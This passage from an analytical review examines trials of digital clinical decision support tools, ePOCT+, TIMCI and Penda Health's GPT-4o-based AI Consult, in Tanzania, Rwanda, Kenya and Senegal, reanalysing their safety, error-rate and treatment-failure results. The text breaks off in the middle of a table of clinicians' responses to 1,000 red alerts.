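Nurses rejected about a quarter of the diagnoses that ePOCT+ proposed. They rarely rejected an antibiotic it recommended, but they added roughly six of their own for every 100 children, about a quarter of all the antibiotics they prescribed. Kulinkina and colleagues think this is too many to be explained by unusual cases outside the guidelines, and blame habit. Habit probably explains most of the added antibiotics, but no independent clinician re-examined the children, so some of the additions may have corrected mistakes by ePOCT+.

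The safety results are less reassuring than Tanzania's. Among all the children followed up, whether or not the nurse had completed the record, clinical failure was 1.14 times as likely with ePOCT+ as under usual care (1.02 to 1.26). This passes the non-inferiority test because the interval lies below the margin of 1.3, but the increase in failures is also statistically significant, which can happen when the margin is wide and the trial is large.

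Severe outcomes, mostly hospital admissions that the nurse had not arranged, occurred in 0.66% of children with ePOCT+ and 0.36% under usual care. Kulinkina's team suspect that the first group of centres had sicker patients from the start, because the increase was not significant when they compared the second group before and after it adopted ePOCT+. That comparison still gave a relative risk of 1.64 (0.94 to 2.85), so it does not rule out harm. Most of the children whose admission the nurse had not arranged had recovered or improved by day 7, and recovery was similar whether or not they had first received an antibiotic.

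ePOCT+ also led nurses to find problems they had been missing. Diagnoses of malnutrition rose from under 0.5% of consultations to about 5%, and anaemia from none to about 8%. According to Swiss TPH's *Digital decision support tool reduces antibiotic prescription by more than 60%*, the project has given the algorithm to Rwanda's health ministry as a module for the national electronic record. That could end the double entry. Swiss TPH, a public health institute in Switzerland, helped develop the tool.

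### The TIMCI trials

TIMCI (Tools for Integrated Management of Childhood Illness) gave clinics in four countries pulse oximeters, in most cases with a decision tree similar to ePOCT+. *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms* (Beynon, Mhalu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in India and Tanzania with 157,677 children under five. In that trial, only the Tanzanian clinics tested the decision tree. A companion paper by Langet, Faye and colleagues (2025) compares care before and after clinics in Kenya and Senegal received the tools.

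| Tool and country | Design | Use of the tree | Antibiotics without it | Antibiotics with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ePOCT+, Tanzania | Randomised | 76% | 73% | 42% |
| ePOCT+, Rwanda | Not randomised | 75% | 80% | 43% |
| TIMCI, Tanzania | Randomised | 75% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| TIMCI, Kenya | Before and after | 77% | 84% | 56% |
| TIMCI, Senegal | Before and after | 41% | 64% | 43% |

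The ePOCT+ rows use the cautious assumption that every child without a recorded treatment got an antibiotic. The Rwandan row covers the first five months, and the Kenyan and Senegalese rows cover children aged 2 to 59 months. In Senegal, a long strike by health workers began two weeks after the launch. In both Kenya and Senegal, fewer children had danger signs in the later period (7% against 12%), which could explain some of the fall in prescribing, although the researchers adjusted for it.

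The two Tanzanian trials make the most useful comparison. In both, clinicians used the decision tree in about three-quarters of consultations, but antibiotic prescribing fell sharply only in the ePOCT+ trial, so differences in uptake can't explain the contrast. Langet and colleagues describe the two trees as almost the same. They point to the ePOCT+ trial's more extensive training and mentoring and its greater emphasis on antibiotics, as well as differences in districts and in how researchers measured prescribing. Kulinkina's team, discussing the results from Kenya and Senegal, add that TIMCI did not include the CRP and haemoglobin tests. These explanations suggest that a decision tree by itself reduces antibiotic prescribing much less than the full ePOCT+ package. Similar tools in Burkina Faso, Nigeria and South Africa have also had little or no effect on prescribing.

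TIMCI's main purpose was to get severely ill children to hospital sooner. Beynon and colleagues counted severe complications, defined as deaths and hospital admissions that were late or happened without a referral. Among Tanzanian children aged 2 to 59 months, these were 0.1 percentage points more common with the tree and oximeter than with usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. They were much rarer than the researchers had expected, so the trial had little power to detect a benefit.

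Children dropped out at each stage of care, starting with the oxygen reading. Clinicians with both tools recorded a reading for only 46% of the children aged 2 to 59 months who should have had one. They found dangerously low oxygen (below 90%) in 93 children in this age group and referred 46 of them. Clinicians with the oximeter alone had referred 16 of 91, so the tree probably made them more likely to act on a low reading. But only nine of the 46 referred children went to a hospital. Eight were admitted, and the researchers found no record that any of them received oxygen.

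## Kenya: uptake, safety and error rates of AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, which are open day and night and have their own laboratories and pharmacies. More than 100 clinical officers see over 1,000 patients a day. Before it turned to an LLM, Penda added decision trees to its electronic records in 2019 and 2020 to remind clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Within a year, and with other quality work going on at the same time, adherence to national guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. But the trees covered few conditions, and clinicians still made mistakes with the many patients who did not fit them.

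Penda built AI Consult and introduced version 1 in February 2024. Clinicians had to click a button to get advice in that version. Version 2, from January 2025, checks every visit automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Both versions use GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that Penda did not train further.

Penda's clinics are better placed to use such a tool than most in the region. Their clinicians have regular training, a working laboratory and a stocked pharmacy, so they can usually act on good advice, which the clinicians in Pinggu often could not. The results may not carry over to rural public clinics, where advice is harder to follow but care also has more room to improve.

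### A tool that waited for a click

With version 1, the clinician wrote notes as usual, clicked the button and chose a summary, a management plan or a comprehensive review of the case. The software sent the record to the model without the patient's identity and showed the text reply on the screen. Each comprehensive review cost about half a US cent.

For *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o and colleagues analysed the logs of all 258,106 visits between 1 February and 1 October 2024. Clinicians used the tool in 56,050 of them (21.7%). The average is low because uptake rose from only 4% of visits to 47% over the eight months. Korom and colleagues reported a higher uptake for version 1, about 60%, probably because they counted later months or fewer kinds of visit. Uptake also differed between clinics. In September 2024, it was 81% of consultations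 at one clinic and 41% at another.

Clinicians preferred short answers. Penda had added the summary after early users complained that replies were too long for a busy clinic, and it soon accounted for 61% of the 75,519 requests. The comprehensive review made up 15%. Some clinicians reserved it for complex cases or used it to learn.

In interviews, clinicians gave several reasons for not clicking. The internet connection sometimes failed. The advice sometimes included drugs that were not sold in Kenya or tests that the clinic did not do, and the model once mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Above all, clinicians skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. That saves time, but a clinician who has misjudged a case may feel as sure as one who has got it right. A tool that runs only on request therefore misses errors that nobody suspects, which was one reason Penda made version 2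 automatic.

Clinicians rated 31% of the replies with a thumbs up or down, and 99.5% of these ratings were positive. A positive rating is weak evidence that the clinician acted on the advice.

### Harmful and helpful advice in 1,469 records

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, examined what clinicians did with version 1's advice. They randomly sampled 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, all using the comprehensive review. The team recruited and trained Kenyan doctors to compare the clinician's notes from before the request, the model's first reply and the final notes.

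The reviewers had a safety concern about 547 of the 1,469 initial records (37%), most often an unsuitable medicine or a serious diagnosis that the clinician had not considered. They judged 86% of the model's replies helpful and 99% consistent with local guidelines.

| Reviewers' finding | Visits | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Reply contained invented or inaccurate content | 50 | 3.4% |
| Reply contained potentially harmful advice | 115 | 7.8% |
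| Harmful advice appeared in the final notes | 67 | 4.6% |
| Clinician removed or reduced an existing risk after the advice | 118 | 8.0% |
| Clinician made no change because of the advice | 917 | 62.4% |

Some of the invented content came from misread Kenyan shorthand, as when the model expanded "FGC", meaning "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". The model also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although this is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Only 50 replies contained invented or inaccurate content, so at least 65 of the 115 harmful replies contained none. Those replies showed poor medical judgement, mostly by suggesting an unsuitable medicine or omitting a serious possible diagnosis. Checking an LLM only for invented facts would therefore miss most of the harmful replies.

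According to the abstract, the clinician "fully mitigated" a risk in all 118 visits, but in the detailed results the risk was gone in 67 and partly remained in 51. Of the 67 visits with harmful advice in the final notes, the clinician seems to have adopted the advice fully in 25 and partly in 42. The tool helped more often than it harmed, by 67 visits to 25 for full effects and by 118 to 67 when partial effects are included.

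In 362 visits, clinicians kept a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the model. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice, which looks like serious automation bias.

Part of this contrast probably comes from how the reviewers counted. When the team re-examined the 37 replies with major safety concerns, most turned out to involve omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician "follows" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following beneficial advice means changing the plan. Because clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits, advice that required no change was bound to be counted as followed more often. These endorsements still do harm by reassuring a clinician who is wrong, but they are weaker evidence of over-reliance than a clinician abandoning a correct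 plan on the model's advice would be.

The severity ratings are also uncertain. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns, and many of the 37 were matters of judgement. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the harmful replies and found no patient who had been harmed. The review had no comparison group, so it cannot show how the same clinicians would have treated similar patients without the tool.

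### Penda's own audit

Penda's quality team had already checked version 1 soon after the launch. It reviewed 100 random cases and scored each reply from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team found no unsafe replies, and gave 64 a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3. It could not score the remaining reply because the notes had too little detail.

Chance can't account for the gap between none in 99 and 115 in 1,469. If 7.8% of replies were harmful, the probability of drawing 99 without a single harmful one would be

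(1 − 0.078)^99 ≈ 0.0003

or about three in 10,000. If the audit had noticed only major concerns, which affected 2.5% of replies in the larger review, the probability would be about 8%. The two results are therefore compatible if the auditors overlooked, or were willing to tolerate, the minor problems.

The scoring method made that likely, because an auditor gave one score to the whole reply, and a page of sound advice with one poor suggestion could still earn a 3 or a 4. Agweyu and colleagues' reviewers answered a separate question about harmful recommendations, and could count a missing diagnosis as harmful. They also saw only comprehensive replies, which had more room for mistakes because they were longer, and which some clinicians requested for harder cases.

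The auditors worked for the company that had built the tool, which may also have affected their findings. The later review was not fully independent either, because Penda's personnel department recruited its reviewers and several Penda staff were co-authors.

An audit of this size could not have shown that the tool was safe, even with perfect judges. If an audit finds no problems in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 3% here. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be 12,000 harmful replies. Korom and colleagues report that the audit helped give Penda's managers the confidence to introduce version 2 more widely.

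### Triggers, thresholds and delay in version 2

Version 2 calls the model whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines) and moves on. The model receives everything in the record so far and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Its instructions summarise Kenyan guidelines and Penda's procedures and give examples of problems for each colour.

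Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red, for serious concerns, opens a window the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the plan or keep it.

Penda took several attempts to choose when the check should run. It first considered the point when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. If the check ran too early, the model reviewed an unfinished note. An early fault caused such checks when a clinician acknowledged a red alert. The software treated the current field as finished and checked it again, often producing another red alert. The engineers found the fault in testing and removed it.

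Too many alerts cause alert fatigue, where clinicians stop paying attention because most alerts are not worth the interruption. The X-ray software in Malawi has a numerical cut-off that a programme can raise, but an LLM adviser has no such cut-off, so Penda had to adjust the wording of the instructions and the examples. Missing vital signs remained a reason for a red alert. Penda relaxed the rule on incomplete histories, even though the gaps were real, because filling them all would have required much longer histories than its clinicians were used to writing. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that the first users got alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

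An alert is of little use if it arrives late, even if it is correct. When Penda switched the tool on in its clinics, the number of simultaneous requests slowed the replies, a problem that testing had not revealed. Programmers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda chose GPT-4o because it was faster than models that reason at length before answering. The green tick also saves time, because without it clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming.

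Some advice arrived too late to change anything because several clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Penda coached them to type during the visit.

For their later randomised trial of version 2, Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of experienced Kenyan family physicians assess 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Safe advice can still interrupt clinicians needlessly. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing an injection, even after writing that the patient was vomiting and could not keep any medicine down.

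### The 2025 comparison of clinicians

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to half of its clinicians at 15 clinics and compared their work with that of the other half. It assigned clinicians at random within each clinic so that both groups treated patients from the same neighbourhoods. The analysis included 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without, because some had left before the start. The first month was an induction period, and the main results come from the seven weeks after it.

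The software ran in shadow mode for clinicians without the tool, with its alerts hidden, so the researchers could compare how often serious alerts arose in each group. This design creates an ethical problem when the hidden advice is right. A young adult in the comparison group with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died, and the software had logged several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

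An infant with low oxygen in the group with the tool also died, during the induction period. The software had issued red alerts that recommended oxygen, but alerts did not appear reliably in those weeks, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Penda's reviewers judged that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths. Staff filed 12 safety reports in all, seven from the group with the tool and five from the other, though such reports miss problems that nobody notices. The tool's advice did not cause harm in any of the reported cases, but in three the tool failed to suggest a safer course. In one of those three, a pregnant woman received a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

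The abstract gives the number of visits as 39,849, but the two groups had 20,589 and 18,990 visits, which add up to 39,579. The patient flow data confirm the lower figure. Consenting patients made 40,745 visits, and 1,166 of these were excluded because clinicians from both groups took part. OpenAI's announcement gives the first group as 20,859, which produces the higher total, so someone probably swapped two digits. A conference abstract of the same study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2026), repeats the wrong total beside the correct group sizes. The wrong total does not affect the error rates, which come from a sample of the visits.

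That sample was 5,666 randomly selected visits. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes without knowing which group a visit came from or that the study concerned AI. They scored the history, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

OpenAI sold the model, paid for the study and advised on the tool's further development. It also selected the panel of doctors and helped with the analysis and writing. Of the 18 authors, 17 worked for OpenAI or Penda. The doctors on the panel did not know which group each case came from, so they could hardly have favoured the tool on purpose. But the two organisations chose what to measure and how to present it, and outsiders can check only the analysis code because privacy rules prevent the release of the patient records.

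### Sixteen per cent fewer diagnostic errors

Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so their practical size depends on how common errors were to begin with. Korom and colleagues also give the number needed to treat, which here means the number of visits with the tool for each visit with an error avoided. For diagnosis it was 18.1, so the absolute reduction was

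1 / 18.1 ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points.

If 5.5 points are 16% of the original rate, that rate was 5.5 / 0.16, or about 35%. The tool therefore reduced diagnostic errors from about 35% of visits to 29%. The same calculation gives the other rates in the table.

| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided | Absolute reduction, in points | Approximate error rate without and with the tool |
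|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 | 8.8 | 28% and 19% |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 | 3.6 | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 | 5.5 | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 | 7.2 | 57% and 49% |

Accounting for clustering by clinician and differences between clinics hardly changed the results for diagnosis and treatment. The reduction in history-taking errors shrank to 25%, and the reduction in testing errors was no longer statistically significant.

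The panel's standard was evidently strict, since it found treatment errors in about half of visits even when clinicians had the tool. When two panel members scored the same visit, their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This disagreement affects both groups alike, so it more likely obscured a real difference than created a false one.

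Most of these errors did not stop patients from recovering. When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), and Penda reached fewer than four in ten patients. The later randomised trial followed patients for 14 days and reached a larger share of them, and it also found no significant difference in treatment failure.

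Patients' reports are a questionable measure of treatment quality. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they expected. Patients may therefore be disappointed when a clinician follows the tool's advice and withholds an unnecessary antibiotic, even if their treatment is better.

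The improvement required longer visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. At 3.4 extra minutes per visit, clinicians spent roughly an hour for each diagnostic error avoided, though they also avoided other kinds of errors in that time. Visits with few checks took about as long in both groups, and the gap widened as the number of checks rose, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra minutes dealing with alerts. Clinicians in Pinggu, who had two to four minutes per patient, could not find the extra time that Penda's clinicians did.

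### The "left in red" rate

During the induction month, Penda's managers noticed that clinicians often closed a red alert and carried on. They began tracking the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. If a clinician fixes the problem, the software rechecks the record and the colour usually changes to yellow or green. A high rate can mean that clinicians do not see the alerts, do not read them or disagree with them.

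At first the left-in-red rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so having the alerts made little difference. Penda then started a campaign. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others individually. Managers presented cases in which an alert had improved someone's care. Each clinician with the tool was told their own rate and how they ranked against the others, and managers publicly recognised those who did well. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in shadow mode.

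Error rates followed a similar pattern. In the induction month, treatment errors were 4.3% lower and diagnostic errors 6.4% lower with the tool, but both differences could have been due to chance. The reductions were clear only in the later weeks. The coaching probably contributed a good deal, but by then Penda had also made the replies faster and the alerts more reliable, and clinicians had a month of practice. The study cannot show how much each of these contributed.

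Clinicians using AI Consult triggered fewer red alerts over time. The share of visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool and stayed at 45% to 50% without it. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have been learning what to write to get a green result, which would lower the rate in the same way.

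The left-in-red rate has a similar weakness as a target. It drops when a clinician corrects a real mistake, but also when a clinician gives up a sound plan to clear a mistaken alert, or adds a phrase to the notes without doing anything differently. Clinicians who reject bad advice, as they should, end up with a worse rate.

The panel's ratings give an idea of how often a clinician might have been right to leave an alert standing:

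| Panel found an error in this category | Last check red | Last check yellow | Last check green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

Errors in history, diagnosis and treatment were most common where the last check was red, but the error rate for tests did not vary with the colour. The panel found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, so a clinician who cleared every red alert would sometimes have changed a decision that the panel considered acceptable. By the end of the study, the most compliant tenth of clinicians ended no visits with a red alert.

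This does not prove that they deferred too much, since an alert can point to a real gap even where the panel saw no serious error, but it does mean that Penda's measure could not have revealed over-reliance. To detect that, someone has to judge each alert and record whether the clinician followed the wrong ones. Agweyu and colleagues' trial panel judged both the advice and the clinicians' responses for 1,000 red alerts, in a setting without extra incentives to comply. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision justified in only 28.4% of cases. Because the advice was nearly always sound, most of the unjustified decisions must have been failures to follow good advice fully. Under-reliance was therefore the more common fault in these clinics, and the campaign addressed the right problem even though its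 measure was one-sided.

### Notes as evidence of care

The panel read only the notes, which the tool had helped to write. According to *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, reviewing notes afterwards shows whether a record is internally consistent but misses what the clinician overlooked or left out. If a clinician does not notice a child's laboured breathing, neither the model nor the panel has that information, and the panel will give a good score to a neat record of a cold even though the child has pneumonia.

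Several of the results fit this objection. The largest improvement was in the history, the category that depends most on what the clinician writes down. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A fuller note can also improve the other scores without any change in care. For example, an injection looks reasonable once the note mentions that the patient is vomiting. Clinicians can also record findings without checking for them, as many using ePOCT+ in Tanzania seem to have done.

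The researchers also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, score the same kind of notes. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings and 19.1% in o3's, compared with 12.7% in the panel's. Korom and colleagues concede that Goodhart's law may apply: a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians had spent weeks adjusting their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model, so other models from the same company may have scored those notes especially favorably.

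But better wording can't explain all of the improvement. Clinicians with the tool also prescribed fewer wrong medicines, which affects treatment as well as the record. In one case, a clinician had ordered the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with diarrhoea but no sign of the parasites it treats. The drug was unlikely to help, and the clinician removed it after a red alert. In another, a two-year-old's blood test showed anaemia that the clinician had not mentioned, and the alert led to a new diagnosis based on that result.

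A prompt can also lead a clinician to go back to the patient. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a heart murmur in an infant and credited AI Consult with helping her catch it. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The notes look the same whether many of the longer histories came about in this way or clinicians mostly added phrases, so the panel may have been measuring better care or only better paperwork.

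The objection is therefore weaker for prescriptions than for diagnoses. The record shows what the clinician prescribed, although the panel still had to trust the notes when it decided whether a drug was appropriate. For diagnoses, nobody examined the patients a second time. Researchers in Nigeria later had doctors re-examine patients, and those doctors disagreed with the reviewers who had seen only the notes.

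## Kenya: the randomised trial of AI Consult

In Penda's early 2025 comparison, doctors who read the clinicians' notes judged that those with AI Consult made fewer errors, but there was little evidence that their patients recovered better. Agweyu and colleagues tested whether the tool improved recovery in a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They followed patients for 14 days and found no significant difference in treatment failure between those whose clinicians had the tool and those whose clinicians did not.

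The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

### Recruitment and exclusions

The trial ran from 22 April to 16 July 2025 at all 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and each patient belonged to the arm of the clinician who treated them. Both arms used the same electronic record, but only the AI Consult arm had the tool active, in version 2 running on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The researchers added no incentives to follow its advice because they wanted to study its routine use.

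Research assistants screened 17,626 patients. They excluded people visiting for planned care such as vaccinations, people they would not be able to contact afterwards, and anyone who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral. The last exclusion is understandable, because emergency patients have little time to read a consent form, but it removed the patients for whom a mistake would be most dangerous.

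Of the eligible patients, 10,591 agreed to take part, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them. The other 1,244 dropped out for these reasons:

| Reason | Patients |
|---|---|
| Treated by a clinician who had not joined the trial | 570 |
| Treated by clinicians from both arms | 306 |
| Treated by several clinicians from the same arm | 254 |
| Not reached for follow-up | 90 |
| No matching electronic record | 13 |
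| Withdrew | 11 |

The abstract's count of 9,691 patients still includes the 90 who were not reached and the 254 who saw several clinicians from one arm.

Agweyu and colleagues call this an intention-to-treat analysis, which normally keeps every randomised participant in their original arm whatever happens later. However, they excluded 560 patients because more than one clinician had treated them. Patients who are still in the clinic at a shift change, or who need a second opinion, are probably sicker than average, so the exclusions may have removed some treatment failures. The exclusions probably did not favour either arm much, since the 254 divided almost evenly (130 with the tool and 124 without).

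The researchers followed up 99.1% of patients, whereas Penda had reached fewer than 40% in the earlier comparison. They lost more patients in the AI arm (61 against 29), but the gap is too small to matter unless the missing patients did far worse than the rest.

### Treatment failure and blinding

Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. A patient counted as a treatment failure if they returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event, such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians, each with 10 to 16 years of experience, decided which cases qualified. Two of them independently reviewed each reported event and judged whether it was related to the original illness. A third settled any disagreement they could not resolve.

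The clinicians knew which arm they were in because they could see whether the tool was on. The patients and the research assistants who phoned them did not know. The panel worked from summaries that left out the clinician's arm and the tool's output. This blinding protects the main result from wishful thinking much better than relying on clinicians' own reports would.

The definition of treatment failure combines very different events. There were 33 hospital admissions and deaths in the whole trial, compared with 196 treatment failures among the analysed patients, so most failures must have been less serious. Most of the information also started with a phone call, which was unlikely to reveal that a clinician had overlooked high blood pressure if the patient felt well two weeks later.

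### The result before and after adjustment

| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The odds of failure are the number of patients who failed treatment divided by the number who did not. Dividing the odds in one arm by the odds in the other gives the crude odds ratio:

(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) ≈ 1.08

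Failure was slightly more common with the tool, but the main analysis gives an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13), which means 23% lower odds of failure with the tool. These results point in opposite directions, and neither is statistically distinguishable from no effect.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports the main analysis's estimate, a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. A reader who saw only one of these news accounts could misunderstand what happened to the raw numbers or what the main analysis estimated.

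### How uneven clinics can reverse a result

The adjusted analysis allows each clinic and each clinician to have a different underlying failure rate, which matters because the two arms were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. Pipeline had 90 patients with the tool and 585 without, and Zimmerman, the largest site, had 1,088 with and 401 without.

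Agweyu and colleagues describe randomising clinicians in blocks, but not separately within each clinic. With about six clinicians per clinic, chance can easily put most of a clinic's patients in one arm. To avoid this in the earlier comparison, Penda had assigned half of the clinicians at each clinic to each arm.

An example with two clinics, Pipeline and Zimmerman, shows how the imbalance can reverse a result. The patient numbers below are real, but the failure rates are invented because the researchers do not report failures by clinic. Suppose treatment is four times as likely to fail at Zimmerman as at Pipeline, perhaps because Zimmerman's patients arrive sicker, and the tool prevents a quarter of failures at both clinics.

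| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 1% of 585 = 5.9 | 0.75% of 90 = 0.7 |
| Zimmerman | 4% of 401 = 16.0 | 3% of 1,088 = 32.6 |
| Both | 21.9 of 986 (2.2%) | 33.3 of 1,178 (2.8%) |

The tool helps at each clinic but appears harmful when their results are combined. Zimmerman's patients make up 92% of those treated with the tool and 41% of the others, and the AI group has a higher failure rate only because it contains more of them. For a fair comparison with the same mix of patients, treatment would have failed in 3.1% of all 2,164 patients without the tool and 2.3% with it.

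In seven of the 16 clinics, the AI arm clearly had more patients than the control arm. Those seven had 65% of the AI arm's patients and 27% of the control arm's. The mix of clinics alone could explain the reversal in the trial, from an odds ratio of 0.77 to 1.08, only if treatment failure were about two and a half times as common in those seven clinics as in the other nine. A difference that large is possible. Korom and colleagues found notable differences in error rates between Penda's clinics, though errors in notes are not the same as treatment failures.

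Busy clinicians could also explain part of the reversal. Because the model allows for clustering, it gives a clinician with 300 patients less than ten times the weight of one with 30. If a few busy clinicians with the tool had unusually high failure rates, they would raise the raw rate more than the adjusted one. This explanation is less comfortable than the first, because the tool would have looked worse among the people who used it most.

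Agweyu and colleagues do not comment on the reversal. They report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. Because there were only about 12 failures per clinic, they used a model that pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them, so the 14 estimates are not independent confirmations of the adjusted result.

The adjusted figure is still the better guide to the tool's effect, because the raw comparison ignores a real imbalance between clinics. Adding patient characteristics, the time of the visit and the clinician's experience to the model gave a similar odds ratio of 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). But because the result changes direction after adjustment, readers need each clinic's failure counts to judge it. The researchers plan to release patient-level data within 12 months of publication, and others could then check which explanation is right.

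### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The family physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and rated them higher when the clinician had the tool. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for completeness. All three differences were much larger than chance would explain.

These ratings, like those in the earlier comparison, depend on what the clinician wrote down. In this trial, clinicians could also copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so a note could improve without any change in what the clinician asked, examined or prescribed. The physicians rating the notes did not know which arm each came from, but they could still give copied text a good score.

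Prescribing was similar with and without the tool, although the numbers were small. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 110 of 145 (76%) with the tool and 135 of 170 (79%) without it. The panel considered the antibiotic decision correct for 42% of these patients with the tool and 46% without it. Of the patients who got malaria drugs, six of 30 with the tool and seven of 29 without it had tested negative or had no test. The odds ratio for incorrect antimalarial prescribing was 0.76, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 3.43, which is compatible with either a large improvement or a large deterioration.

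The chronic conditions are a better test because they involved more patients. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed with the tool and 5.5% of those assessed without it. That difference could be due to chance, but new diagnoses should have risen if the tool were catching illness that busy clinicians overlook. Among the newly diagnosed patients, 17% started treatment in the AI arm and 24% in the other. The tool also made no clear difference to how often clinicians diagnosed malnutrition in young children or referred them to a nutritionist.

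The only significant difference was in diabetes risk, and it was in an unexpected direction. Clinicians classified 50% of patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes with the tool and 54% without it (p = 0.023). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool helped clinicians recognise people who already had diabetes, which moved them out of the at-risk group. That would require about 135 additional patients with known diabetes in the AI arm, which seems a lot given that the trial recorded only 32 and 33 diagnoses in the two arms. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation, because the researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. In both arms, clinicians tested fewer than 6% of the patients they considered at risk.

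PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a summary from before the trial, also described plans to examine whether the tool changed decisions to refer patients for more advanced care. The published results give referral rates only for malnourished children.

### Cost, time and satisfaction

Average spending on antibiotics was $3.71 per patient with AI Consult and $3.85 without it. The adjusted saving was 15 cents (4 to 25), and the model cost 4 cents per patient to run. Clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics, since the share of feverish patients who received any was about the same in both groups. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software.

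The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both arms. In the earlier comparison, AI Consult had added more than three minutes. Clinicians may have become quicker with practice, but they may also have spent less time on the alerts without Penda's campaign.

Among 826 patients interviewed on the day of their visit, the median satisfaction score was 4 out of 5 both with and without the tool, and 95% said the consultation was about the right length. Patients never saw the tool's screen, so they had little reason to notice a difference.

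### Responses to 1,000 red alerts

Of the 1,000 red alerts the panel reviewed, clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% and ignored it in 23.2%. The table shows their responses by the quality of the advice.

| Panel's view of the advice | Alerts | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
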